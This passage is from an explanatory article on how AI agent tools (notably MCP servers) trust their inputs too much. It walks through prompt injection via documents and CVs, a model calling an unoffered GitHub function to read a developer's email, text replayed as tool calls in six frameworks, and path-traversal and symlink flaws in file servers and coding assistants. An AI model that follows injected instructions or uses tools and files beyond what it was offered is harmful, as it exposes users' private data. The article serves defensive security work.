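# Closed-world assumptions in the tool interfaces of AI agents

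## How a tool call gets from a model to a machine

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are small programs it can call to read files, run commands or open web pages. Web pages, documents, other tools and the model's own mistakes can all determine which file a tool opens or which address it contacts, but developers wrote many of these tools as if only a trusted person could set their inputs. This is a closed-world assumption, which means the designer treats the callers and input sources they had in mind as the only ones that exist. Finding these assumptions requires some knowledge of how a computer turns a model's text into actions.

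A language model only produces text. Without tools, it suggests a list of steps and a person carries them out one by one, as *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes. With tools, the model can instead produce a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives a value for each of its arguments, or inputs. A dispatcher, which some writers call the orchestration layer, reads the call and runs the matching code, called the tool handler. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up this system and is entitled to configure it.

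Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies the available operations and the format of their inputs. The model decides when to request them but never runs anything itself.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "summarise notes.txt" to an agent that has a single tool for reading files. Along with the user's words, the dispatcher sends the model a definition of that tool. Here is one in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools:

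```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Return the text of a file in the project folder.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Name of the file to read"
      }
    },
    "required": ["path"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The dispatcher later uses the name to find the right code. The description is in plain English, for the model to read. The last part is a schema, written in a common notation called JSON Schema, which lists the arguments and their types. This schema defines one required argument, `path`, of type "string" (a run of text), and allows no other arguments.

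Tool definitions reach the model as text. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows that Anthropic builds a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, from the tool definitions and the operator's instructions. OpenAI also puts the definitions in the system message, and OpenAI's *Function calling* warns developers that the definitions count against the model's input limit. The prompt doesn't include the handler's code, so the model has to rely on what the tool's author wrote about it. Anthropic rates a detailed description as by far the biggest factor in how well a tool performs.

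To summarise the file, the model first has to read it, so it answers with a call:

```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "arguments": { "path": "notes.txt" }
}
```

This is still only text. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, a study of security flaws in tools, stress that a tool call is a piece of model output which the dispatcher interprets as a request to execute something. The dispatcher parses the text, looks for a tool called `read_file`, runs a schema check on the arguments and passes "notes.txt" to the handler. (A model can ask for several calls in one answer, and OpenAI advises developers to write their code on the expectation that it will.)

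When the handler tries to open the file, the operating system decides whether to allow it by checking the account that the handler's process runs under. The model has no part in that decision. If the process runs under the user's own account, the handler can open anything the user can, including tax returns. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which scanned the code of 39,884 open-source collections of MCP tools, observes that such tools often run with direct access to local files, processes and the network.

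Finally, the dispatcher wraps the contents of notes.txt in a result and sends the model a second request containing the user's original message, the model's call and the result. The model may then write its summary or call another tool. The dispatcher repeats the process for each further call, and the loop ends only when the model responds without calling a tool.

The result can influence the next call because it is now in the model's context, the text the model uses to generate its next output. If notes.txt ends with the line "the figures are in budget.txt", the model may well call `read_file` again with the path "budget.txt", a name that neither the operator nor the user typed.

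Designers often want the model to copy a value from one tool's result into its next call. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tool calls, gives the example of a shopping cart. One tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model includes in its next call to add an item. *Tools* recommends this pattern for any tool that has to keep information between calls. It also warns that the identifier is only a name, so where callers log in, the server should check on every call that the caller may use that basket.

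Error messages take the same route. When a travel tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, the message goes back to the model, which can use the text to choose a better date and try again.

### What a schema check covers

A schema check tests whether the arguments have the declared names and types. For `read_file`, it rejects a call that omits `path`, gives the number 7 as the path, or adds an undeclared argument. It accepts "notes.txt", but also the name of a file that does not exist or is in another folder, because those are strings too. The restriction to the project folder appears only in the description, which the model receives but the check does not use.

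Models do not always produce calls that fit the schema. OpenAI's strict mode makes them do so reliably; without it, adherence is what the company calls "best effort". Strict mode requires, among other things, that the schema forbid undeclared arguments and mark every declared one as required. OpenAI's JavaScript sample for a horoscope tool relies on strict mode. The code parses the arguments and passes the star sign to the function without further checks, which is acceptable when so little is at stake.

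It is hard to make tool calls safe through a schema alone because JSON, the text format of these calls, has only a few types, such as strings, numbers and true-or-false values. File paths, web addresses and database queries are all strings. One of the MCP maintainers' examples is a tool that runs queries in SQL, the standard database language. Its two arguments are the query and the region where it should run. The schema gives both the type "string", although the region is a short label and the query is a small program. Ananto and colleagues make the same point with a query and a web address, which share a type but need quite different checks.

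A schema can also restrict an argument to a fixed list of values. A weather tool can declare that its unit must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit", and the check then rejects anything else. OpenAI encourages developers to use such lists so that nonsensical calls can't be expressed. But a fixed list works only where the developer knows all the acceptable values in advance, and the files in a working folder change from day to day. For arguments like `path`, the check mostly confirms that a call is well formed, and a well-formed call can still contain a value that an outsider chose.

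### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. MCP is appealing because a developer can write a tool once and many different agents can use it. When the project released the current version on 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

An MCP server is a program that offers tools and contains their handlers. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor. It creates MCP clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A client first requests a list of tools from its server, and the host passes their definitions to the model. When the model calls a tool, the client forwards the call to the server, which runs the handler. The host and the server split the dispatcher's work, and they may well come from different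 developers.

That split raises the question of who checks the arguments. MCP's maintainers require the server to validate all tool inputs. They also recommend that the client show those inputs to the user before sending them, and that a person always be able to refuse a call. MCP cannot enforce any of this. Sun and colleagues point out that the standard fixes the format of a call but doesn't specify what privileges a server has or ensure that its code matches its description. In practice, they write, the task of building safe arguments falls to the agent by default.

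Clients and servers have two standard ways to connect:

- In the first, which has the name stdio (short for "standard input and output"), the client starts the server as a process on the same machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) has the two exchange messages as lines of text, over the input and output channels that an operating system gives every process. Unless someone arranges otherwise, the server runs under the same account as the client that started it.
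- The second is a network connection called Streamable HTTP. Here the server is an independent process, perhaps on another computer, and can handle many clients at once. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, each message from a client is a separate web request to a single address.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) gives messages the same meaning over stdio and over a network, so a handler may need no code changes to move from one to the other. The move does change who can call it. A stdio server takes messages from the program that launched it, while a network server can receive them from anything that can reach its address and must decide for itself which callers to accept.

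### Who can influence an argument

Even when only one program can send calls to a tool, several parties can have a hand in what the calls contain. For the `path` argument of `read_file` they are these:

- The operator chooses the tools, writes the standing instructions and sets fixed values such as the location of the project folder. An operator can also keep an argument away from the model altogether. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in what their code already knows, such as the number of an order that the user has just picked from a menu.
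- The user types the request. In the example, "notes.txt" came from there.
- The author of any page or document that the model reads can put a name or an address in front of it, as the line about budget.txt did. This person may be a colleague or a complete stranger, and need not know that the agent exists.
- Another tool contributes its results and its error messages. A search tool that returns a list of file names practically writes the next `path`. Tool authors also supply descriptions, which the model reads before it does anything, and the MCP maintainers tell clients to distrust the labels that a server attaches to its tools' behaviour unless they trust the server.
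- The model itself can get a value wrong. It may write "note.txt" for "notes.txt", or guess at a folder that sounds plausible, without anyone having tried to mislead it.

These origins are indistinguishable by the time the handler runs, because the call contains a string but no record of where it came from. Ananto and colleagues consider an attacker who works through user prompts, retrieved content or the output of other tools. They conclude that a tester should treat every argument that passes the schema check as potentially hostile.

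The deliberate form of this influence is prompt injection, in which text placed in material a model reads leads the model to act on a third party's instructions. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey, although the operator meant the CV only as material to assess. This can happen because a model receives instructions and data as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in line between the two, whereas a database can keep a query apart from the data it handles. Developers can train models to give outside text less weight, and can mark it as data, but David C thinks there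 is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. For an agent with tools, David C advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to those tools. The attacks are also getting harder to spot. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones increasingly resemble the social engineering that con artists use on people.

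### CVE and CWE numbers

Security researchers label the resulting flaws with two kinds of number. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly catalogued flaw in a particular product. Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws in MCP servers, for which they had obtained 67 CVE numbers. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a type of flaw. For example, CWE-22 is path traversal, which means reaching a file outside the folder a tool is supposed to stay in.

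## What the closed-world assumption is and why it fails

The handler behind `read_file` could be two lines long. It joins the project folder's location to the `path` argument, then opens whatever file the result leads to. This works as intended if the file is inside the project folder. The handler relies on that condition but does nothing to ensure it, so whoever supplies the path must do so.

Programmers routinely write functions that rely on callers to supply valid inputs. A program in which every function rechecked every input would be slow and hard to read, so a programmer writing a square-root function may state that the input must not be negative. Relying on callers is sound only if every party that can produce an input ensures that it meets the condition. A programmer who controls all the code that calls a function can confirm this by reading that code.

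Let I be the set of parties the designer imagined could determine an input, and let R be the set of parties who really can.

- The designer has verified that, for every party in I, every input the party can produce satisfies P.
- The handler needs this to be true for every party in R.

The designer's checks guarantee what the handler needs only if every party in R is also in I. The closed-world assumption is the belief that every party in R is in I. A party in R but not in I may send only good values for years, but the designer has no grounds for expecting that.

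Connecting a model to outside content enlarges R. When a developer tests `read_file` from a keyboard, R contains only the developer, who owns all the files. Once a colleague connects the tool to an agent that reads email, R includes anyone who can send the user a message. (Counting the model as the only caller leads to the same conclusion, because its possible outputs now include whatever the text it reads may suggest.) The handler's code hasn't changed, but the developer verified P for far fewer inputs than can now arrive.

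### A check that nobody makes

The assumption is easiest to miss when several people build a system together. Suppose the project folder is next to a folder called "accounts", and the user asks an agent to summarise a client's meeting notes. According to the notes, the figures are in "../accounts/budget.txt", where the two dots mean "go up one folder". The model calls `read_file` with that path.

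The operator expected the model to stay inside the project folder because the tool's description mentions it. But the description and the line in the notes are both only sentences in the model's context.

The path is a string, so it passes the schema check that the dispatcher's developer wrote. A dispatcher may serve hundreds of tools by different authors and has no general way to tell which strings are file names, so the developer left the meaning of the arguments to the tools.

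The handler's author assumed that any call that arrived would be legitimate because a model had read the description and a dispatcher had validated the arguments, so the handler opens the file. The operating system allows this because the user has permission to read both folders, and the client's summary may now include the user's accounts.

All of these people had a plausible reason to leave the check to someone else, and nobody made it. The check belongs in the handler, which has both the folder's location and the final path. The handler should work out where the path leads and refuse anything outside the folder. Many handlers lack such checks. Ananto and colleagues ran the tools of 273 MCP servers on hostile inputs and verified flaws in 118 of the servers.

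Dispatchers can have the same gap. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026), from the AI company Answer.AI, describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with a GitHub client that had many functions. The developer offered the model only `list_issues`, but the model called `get_me` and obtained the developer's email address. This worked because a model can write any name, and the dispatcher looked up that name among all the functions it had. The false assumption was that a model can call only the tools it is offered. The fix is to check each name against the list of offered tools, and Answer.AI has added this check to its own libraries.

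### Where the name comes from

The phrase "closed-world assumption" comes from database theory. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) asked what answer a database should give when it has no record of something. In Reiter's airline example, if the database has no entry saying that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, a person who consults it will conclude that the flight doesn't connect the two cities.

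In ordinary logic, a missing entry leaves a statement unknown rather than false. Reiter therefore proposed adding the negation of every basic statement that the stored facts do not prove, then answering questions from the enlarged set. Suppose a school has four teachers, and its records show that two of them teach student B. Without these negations, the question "who does not teach B?" has no answers. With them, the answer is the other two teachers.

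The rule saves a lot of space because false statements vastly outnumber true ones in most domains. But if a database records only that a flight goes either to Paris or to Lyon, neither destination is provable, so the rule makes both false, which contradicts the record. (Reiter proved that this can't happen in Horn databases, a large class that excludes such either-or facts.) More fundamentally, the rule presumes total knowledge of the domain, which Reiter thought was justified in most applications.

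The closed-world assumption is reasonable for an airline, which decides what flights it operates and can therefore keep a complete list of them. A tool's author has much less control over the list of callers, because someone else may choose which model to connect and strangers write the documents that model reads. Reiter stated the assumption openly, as a convention for answering questions, whereas tool authors seldom write theirs down. For example, they have no record of a web page setting the `path` argument, so they assume it can't happen.

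Security researchers rarely use "closed-world assumption" in this way. They usually speak of implicit trust, or of a trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and so needs checking. Ananto and colleagues, for instance, place such a boundary between the model, the dispatcher and the tool. These terms describe where a check is missing, while "closed-world assumption" describes the belief that led someone to leave it out.

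The phrase can also refer to a defence. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, proposes that the dispatcher enforce the closed world by keeping a registry of all tools and their arguments and rejecting any call that doesn't match it, such as a call to an invented tool. Iyer notes that the check still accepts a call with well-formed arguments to a real tool that the operator did not mean to offer at the time. A registry of every function in the GitHub client would therefore have let `get_me` through, and a separate permission check would have been needed to stop it.

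### Older versions of the same mistake

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for systems that several people share. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check of authority for every access to every object. They add that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, since the authority may have changed.

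Tool handlers usually can't identify who chose the values in a tool call, because the call doesn't record it. A handler therefore can't check whether that person is allowed to read a requested file. It can still check the value against a fixed rule, such as requiring file paths to stay inside the project folder.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that systems refuse access by default and list the cases in which to permit it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and a user soon complains. If the mistake is in a list of prohibitions, it tends to let something through, which can go unnoticed because people don't normally try to use access they shouldn't have. This helps explain how closed-world assumptions survive testing. A team may run `read_file` thousands of times on ordinary file names without finding that it also opens files elsewhere.

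#### The confused deputy

A handler can also become unsafe without any change to its code. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. To collect statistics on how customers used the programming language, the company gave the compiler permission to write files in the system directory where the statistics were kept. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the company lost its billing information.

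Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of a caller who lacks that authority. The code relied on the assumption that anyone who names an output file is entitled to write to it. This assumption was true when the programmers wrote the code, and Hardy insists that the code was correct at that time, but the assumption became false when the company added the licence.

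The obvious repairs don't work well. Refusing to write in other directories would have blocked customers who had good reasons to do so. Refusing to write in the system directory would have blocked people with legitimate access, and the directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code. Banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare did let the compiler declare whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

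Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and permits access to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

The handler of `read_file` is in much the same position as the compiler. It opens files with the authority of the account it runs under, but someone else supplies the file name. Tymshare's operating system could at least identify the customer who had started the compiler. With a tool call, "the caller" is hard to identify, because the user may have asked for a summary, a stranger may have written the file name, and a model may have combined the two.

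#### ActiveX controls

The closest precedent for agent tools is probably ActiveX, Microsoft's technology for reusable Windows components. From 1996, web pages in Internet Explorer could use these components, called "controls", which ran with all the user's permissions. If a developer marked a control as "safe for scripting", scripts on any web page could call its functions.

Microsoft (1999) issued a patch for two controls that had this marking by mistake. Developers used one, scriptlet.typelib, to generate files that describe components, and it could create and change files on the user's computer. Windows diagnostic software used the other, Eyedog, which could read system settings. The controls were evidently meant for developers and diagnostic programs, but any web page could call them. The patch removed the marking from scriptlet.typelib, so that the browser would ask the user before loading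 it, and set a "kill bit" for Eyedog, which stops the browser from loading it at all.

A control in Office 2000 had an even narrower purpose. It powered the help system's "Show Me" feature, which demonstrated a task by operating the program for the user. It too was marked incorrectly. The CERT Coordination Center, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that a malicious page could use it to reduce the user's security, for example with a script that opened the macro security dialog box.

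*Vulnerability Detection in ActiveX Controls through Automated Fuzz Testing* (Dormann and Plakosh, 2008) reports that developers wrongly marked controls as safe in many cases, and that a virus called KAK widely exploited the scriptlet.typelib control. Dormann and Plakosh counted 2,701 components in a standard installation of Windows XP, of which 375 had a marking that let web pages call them or supply their starting data. These 375 were exposed to hostile input, but many may have handled it well. Dormann and Plakosh could not automate the search for dangerous functions, because a function's name may not reveal what it does, so a person had to try them.

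Twenty invited experts had discussed the problem at a workshop in 2000. The CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000) observes that scripts can use controls in ways their authors never anticipated, and concludes that each control must behave well whatever inputs it receives and in whatever order. The experts worried less about malicious controls than about attackers "repurposing" legitimate ones. Digital signatures did little to prevent this because they show who made a control and that nobody has altered it, but don't limit who can call it.

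Microsoft's *Designing Secure ActiveX Controls* similarly advises developers never to assume that an input meets requirements, and not to mark a control as safe for scripting unless absolutely necessary. If it is necessary, the developer can restrict the control to particular websites. The code then contains a list of the callers the designer imagined, and calls from any others fail.

### Text that turns into a tool call

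The comparison with ActiveX is imperfect in one respect: a hostile web page could call a control directly, whereas an attacker who goes through an agent has to get a model to produce the call, which the model may not do. However, Ananto and colleagues got a model to produce a call just by asking it to repeat text they had written in the format that a dispatcher recognises as a tool call. The dispatcher then ran the repeated text as a call. They reproduced this in six widely used frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, MAF, ADK 2.0, AutoGen, Strands and CrewAI.

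These dispatchers treated the copied text as a request to act, although people can usually tell a quoted instruction from a real one. The false assumption is that output in the form of a tool call reflects the model's own choice of tool and arguments. In this case, whoever supplied the text chose both. Nothing in a call authenticates it, so tools have to treat its arguments as untrusted. The demonstration shows that this can happen in all six frameworks. It doesn't measure how often it would work against a deployed product, which depends partly on the model and its instructions.

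Text can also turn into an action when nobody intends it. In *When Tool Call JSON Leaks Onto Your Filesystem*, Wu Long analyses bug report 56560 from the agent platform OpenClaw. A user had asked an agent to run some web searches. The underlying model, Kimi K2.5, produced broken fragments of tool calls, and the user later found files and folders in the agent's workspace whose names were pieces of JSON. One folder was named `. "path": "`, including the quotation marks.

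On Wu Long's reading, three things went wrong in succession:

1. The model's output did not match the expected format. The request had passed through two intermediary services, either of which might have garbled the format along the way.
2. The parser, the part of the dispatcher that turns text into calls, was receiving the output piece by piece. When the pieces failed to form a valid call, it should have reported an error, but the fragments went on to the tool that writes files.
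3. That tool accepted the fragments as paths and created the files and folders.

The write tool was safe only if the parser passed it only complete calls. The result here was mostly clutter, although a developer could easily have committed the stray files to a shared code repository. Wu Long calls this a confused deputy problem. That seems a loose fit, because the agent was presumably allowed to write in its own workspace, and the problem was that nobody had asked for those files.

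Wu Long recommends that the parser produce either a valid call or an error, and that the write tool reject paths containing line breaks, braces, quotation marks or control characters. The parser repair is stronger because it removes the whole class of failure. The path check would have caught these fragments, but it is a list of prohibitions of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, and a fragment without any of those characters would still get through.

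### Would a model that resists prompt injection be enough?

Someone might object that this is a problem with models. If developers could train a model never to follow instructions in the material it reads, strangers could no longer steer its tool calls. R would shrink back to the parties the designer expected, and the old handlers would be safe again.

This is partly right. Better resistance makes attacks through web pages and documents rarer, and it protects against harm that a handler can't detect, such as an email with the wrong contents sent to a permitted address. Resistance may never be complete, as David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects. Even if it were, the handler of `read_file` would still depend on every path leading inside the project folder, and a model that ignores every stranger's instructions can still supply a path that leads outside it.

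One reason the assumption fails is that models make mistakes. Trilogy AI's *Taming Tool Calling with Kimi K2.5* describes several weeks with a group of 23 agents, 18 of which mainly used Kimi K2.5. The model often confused the tool for reading files with the tool for running commands, and put whole commands, and once the draft of an email, into the `path` argument. In one session it repeated the same kind of error more than twenty times. In a more serious incident, which involved no attacker, an agent that managed investments used the wrong command with the wrong arguments and funded a paused project. The team then wrote a fixed script that validates its inputs and contains the right command and the user's identity, so the model supplies only the project and the amount.

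Kimi K2.5 is a cheap model, and the team found Anthropic's Claude models much more reliable at choosing tools. But stronger models also make faulty calls. Iyer tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, with prompts meant to induce them. When the models wrote their calls as free text, all ten produced some faulty calls, at rates from 13% for Opus to 57%. A model with 675 billion parameters did about as badly as one with 7 or 8 billion. These rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday use, and they don't measure error alone, because some of the prompts imitated prompt injection.

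Iyer found far fewer faulty calls when the model provider enforced the schema. The ten models invented tools 3 times, compared with 34 times in free text. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains that software can enforce a schema as the model writes each token, or fragment of text, by ruling out any token that would break it. If the schema allows only the fields `oldText` and `newText`, the model can't produce a field called `type`. This prevents invented fields, but the model can still give a well-formed path that is wrong.

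The assumption also fails because the user of a public service may be anyone, and even a model that resists prompt injection is supposed to do what its user asks. Suppose a shop's support agent has a tool for looking up orders, and the tool runs under an account that can read every customer's order. If a customer types in someone else's order number, the model passes it to the tool. The tool is then a confused deputy, even though no third party has injected anything. To fix this, the dispatcher should take the customer's identity from the login, and the handler should refuse orders that belong to anyone else.

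A model that distinguishes instructions from data can still pass a tool an argument that someone other than the user chose. If a user asks an agent to open the file mentioned in a colleague's email, the model follows only the user's instruction, but it has to copy the file name from the email. Training a model to refuse such requests would make it useless for much ordinary work.

Finally, some callers are not models. Once an MCP server accepts network connections, other programs may be able to call it directly. Even a perfect model could not protect against those calls, because they never pass through it.

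## File tools and the limits of an allowed folder

An operator who gives an agent a file tool usually wants it to work only in one folder. Path containment, the check missing from `read_file`, keeps the tool inside that folder, called the root. The check takes a few lines of code but is easy to get wrong. In 2025 researchers found a faulty version in the reference MCP server for files and no check in the one for Git, a program that records the history of a project's files. Reference servers matter more than most because other developers learn from them. Shahar Tal, who runs the security company Cyata, told The Hacker News (2026) that the Git server is "the one developers are expected to copy".

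### Where a path really leads

Several paths can lead to the same file. The path `drafts/../notes.txt` leads to `notes.txt` because the two dots mean the parent folder. An absolute path, which begins with a slash, starts from the top of the file system whatever folder the program is working in. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that redirects to another location, so a folder called `latest` may be somewhere else on the disk.

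Joining the root to the request doesn't keep the result inside the root. In Python, joining `/srv/work` to the absolute path `/srv/plans.txt` gives `/srv/plans.txt`, because the second path silently replaces the first. A containment check therefore has to look at the destination:

1. Convert the root to its real absolute form, following every link and removing every "..".
2. Do the same for the requested path, starting from the root if the path is relative.
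3. Split both results at the slashes and require the names in the root to match the first names in the request, one by one.

If the root consists of the names r₁ to rₘ and the request consists of the names q₁ to qₙ, the third step requires that n ≥ m and qᵢ = rᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

If the root is `/srv/work`, a handler that compares paths name by name refuses a request for `/srv/work-old/keys.txt`, because the second names, "work" and "work-old", differ. Programmers often check instead whether the text of the request starts with the text of the root. This request passes that check, so the handler opens a file in a neighbouring folder. Adding a slash to the end of the root before comparing would fix this case, but it wouldn't help with links.

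The table compares the two checks for the root `/srv/work`, where `latest` is a link to `/srv/archive/may`. The prefix check here removes ".." but doesn't follow links.

| Request | Real location | Prefix check | Containment check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/srv/work/notes.txt` | allows | allows |
| `drafts/../notes.txt` | `/srv/work/notes.txt` | allows | allows |
| `../plans.txt` | `/srv/plans.txt` | refuses | refuses |
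| `/srv/work-old/keys.txt` | `/srv/work-old/keys.txt` | allows | refuses |
| `latest/report.txt` | `/srv/archive/may/report.txt` | allows | refuses |

The order in which `..` and links are resolved also matters. If a handler simplifies `latest/../notes.txt` as text, it gets `notes.txt`, which is inside the root. A Unix system follows the `latest` link before going up a directory, so it reaches `/srv/archive/notes.txt`. Windows removes the `..` without following the link (Neil, 2025, *Traversal-resistant file APIs*). It is safer to have the operating system resolve the path than to imitate it. The handler also needs to resolve the root. If `/srv/work` is a link to another disk, the real paths of its files don't begin with `/srv/work`, and a handler that resolved only the requested path would refuse them all.

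The *path_security* module in the official Python SDK for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides `safe_join`, which rejects absolute paths, resolves the root and the joined path, and raises an error unless the joined path is inside the root. The module also has a cruder test for use when the root is unknown. It reads the path from left to right, adding one for each folder name and subtracting one for each "..", and reports an escape if the count drops below zero. Unlike a search for two dots, this test accepts a harmless version range such as `1.0..2.0`, but it can't detect a symbolic link that leads outside the folder.

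A tool that creates `summary.txt` can't resolve the whole path because the file doesn't exist yet, so the handler has to resolve the parent folder and check that it is inside the allowed folder. One of the flaws in the Filesystem server came from this special case.

### Two flaws in the Filesystem server

The Filesystem server lets a model read, write and list files in folders that the operator names when starting it. *EscapeRoute*, by Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, describes two ways to reach files outside those folders. Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and version 2025.7.1 fixed them on 1 July.

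The simpler flaw, CVE-2025-53110, was the text comparison that fails on `/srv/work-old`. The code treated any path starting with the root's text as inside the root, so a model could list, read and change files in a neighbouring folder whose name began with the root folder's name. The repair is to compare whole folder names. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), the public advisory, rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and the rating reflects that an attack depends on particular conditions. Here, such a neighbouring folder must exist, which is not rare when people keep copies called "work-old" or "work-backup".

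CVE-2025-53109 is more instructive because the server did follow links and did check where they led. In outline, the code ran like this:

```
try:
    real = resolve(path)
    if real is outside the root: raise an error
    return real
if any error occurs:
    # meant for files that don't exist yet
    if the parent folder is inside the root: return path
```

The programmer expected an error at this point to mean that the file didn't exist yet, but the refusal in the third line was also an error. When a link led outside the root, the code raised the refusal, caught it, and went on to the less strict test for new files. That test checked the folder containing the link, which was inside the root, and approved the path. The test for new files should run only when the operating system reports that the file doesn't exist, and a refusal should be final.

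This flaw gave access to any file that the server's account could read or write. Beber went further and got a Mac to open its Calculator. Operating systems start some programs automatically from files on the disk, so anyone who can write those files can choose the program. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) also gives this flaw a score of 7.3, which seems low compared with the first flaw because this one had much wider consequences.

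An attack needed a link in the right place, and the server's tools, as Beber lists them, don't include one for making links. In Beber's demonstration, a second, less privileged user of the same computer made the link. This is less of a worry on a machine with one user, but links can also arrive inside other people's files. Neil mentions archives, which can contain links that a program writes to the disk when it unpacks the archive.

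Beber also reports that Claude, the model in the test, called the tool that lists the allowed folders, found that it had already been working in a folder that wasn't on the list, and wrote that this might be a security vulnerability.

### Files that a check never reaches

A correct check protects only the files it runs on. Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, describes a small file server, written by another developer, that gave models two ways to reach a file. The server refused when a model asked to read a file through a link that led outside the allowed folder, but it returned matching text from the same file when the model searched the folder for a word. The search checked only the folder where it started, then went through everything below it and followed any links. The developer had assumed that everything beneath an approved folder is inside it.

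The fix is to resolve and check every entry during the search. Eve, a pseudonymous reporter who signs as an "automated security researcher", found that the reference Filesystem server now does this, as do two others, and concluded that the error isn't systemic. That conclusion is reasonable for the handful of servers involved. The report came out a day after Eve notified the maintainer, who had not yet replied.

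Agents' built-in file tools have had the same problems. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of file access by MCP servers, notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had both a prefix-matching flaw and a link-following one. IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks* reports that Maor Dokhanian of the security company Wiz found a link-following flaw in six coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. A downloaded project can contain a link that is named like an ordinary settings file but points to a file outside the project. When the assistant edits the apparent settings file, it changes the outside file instead.

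Many such assistants ask the user to approve an edit first. This did not reliably help, because the request could look like a harmless change within the project, and in some cases the assistant wrote the file before the user saw any request. The displayed file name is good evidence of what will change only if it matches the actual destination. An assistant should therefore resolve the path before asking for approval, and either refuse the edit or show the user the real location.

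### Between checking and opening

Even the result of a correct path check can be out of date by the time the handler acts on it, because the operating system looks up a path again each time a program uses it. Suppose the handler checks `/srv/work/drafts/plan.txt` and finds it inside the root. Before the handler opens the file, another program replaces the folder `drafts` with a link to `/srv/private`. The handler then opens `/srv/private/plan.txt`.

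Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. It is a small instance of Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about reusing the result of an earlier check. `safe_join` has this limit too, and its documentation tells developers to add further protection if anything else may change the folder while the handler runs.

The gap is harmless if nothing else can write to the folder, but this is rarely true of an agent's working folder. The agent may have another tool that runs commands there, and since a model can request several calls at once, a program the agent itself started could swap the folder during the gap.

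To close the gap, the handler has to stop looking up the root by name. When a program opens a folder, the operating system gives it a handle that keeps referring to the same folder even if someone renames it. The handler can follow the path one name at a time, opening each folder relative to the handle of the one above and refusing any step that would lead out of the root. Each step starts from a folder that is already open, so swapping a name higher up has no effect.

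Few programmers should write this themselves. Neil's article introduces `os.Root`, a ready-made version for the programming language Go. It accepts links and ".." as long as they stay inside the folder. On Linux, the operating system can do the whole job in one request. According to the manual page *openat2(2)*, the setting `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the request fail if any part of the path leads outside the folder the handle refers to. It rejects absolute links even when they lead back in. If something moves during the lookup and Linux can't guarantee that a ".." stayed inside, the program gets an error and can try again. According to the same page, the FreeBSD operating system had an earlier setting of this kind, but a bug left it effectively insecure and FreeBSD later replaced it.

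Handles have limits as well:

- An administrator can make one folder appear inside another with a bind mount, and `os.Root` will go through it. Neil's reasoning is that ordinary users can create links but can't create bind mounts. Linux has a separate setting that refuses to cross them, though the manual warns that using it everywhere may break systems that work.
- Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, has no functions for opening a file relative to a handle. Neil says that `os.Root` is still vulnerable to the race there. The reference Filesystem server also runs on Node.js, so its check probably still has the gap.

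Neil advises against using `os.Root` in a program that saves its output wherever the user asks, because the user typed the file name and may choose any location. That advice is sound when a person runs the program, but not when a developer offers it to a model as a tool.

### A limit that the Git server did not apply

A repository is a project that Git tracks. Its history and settings are in a hidden folder called `.git`. The reference Git server gives a model tools for everyday operations on a repository, such as showing recent changes. An operator can start the server with the `--repository` setting to limit it to one repository.

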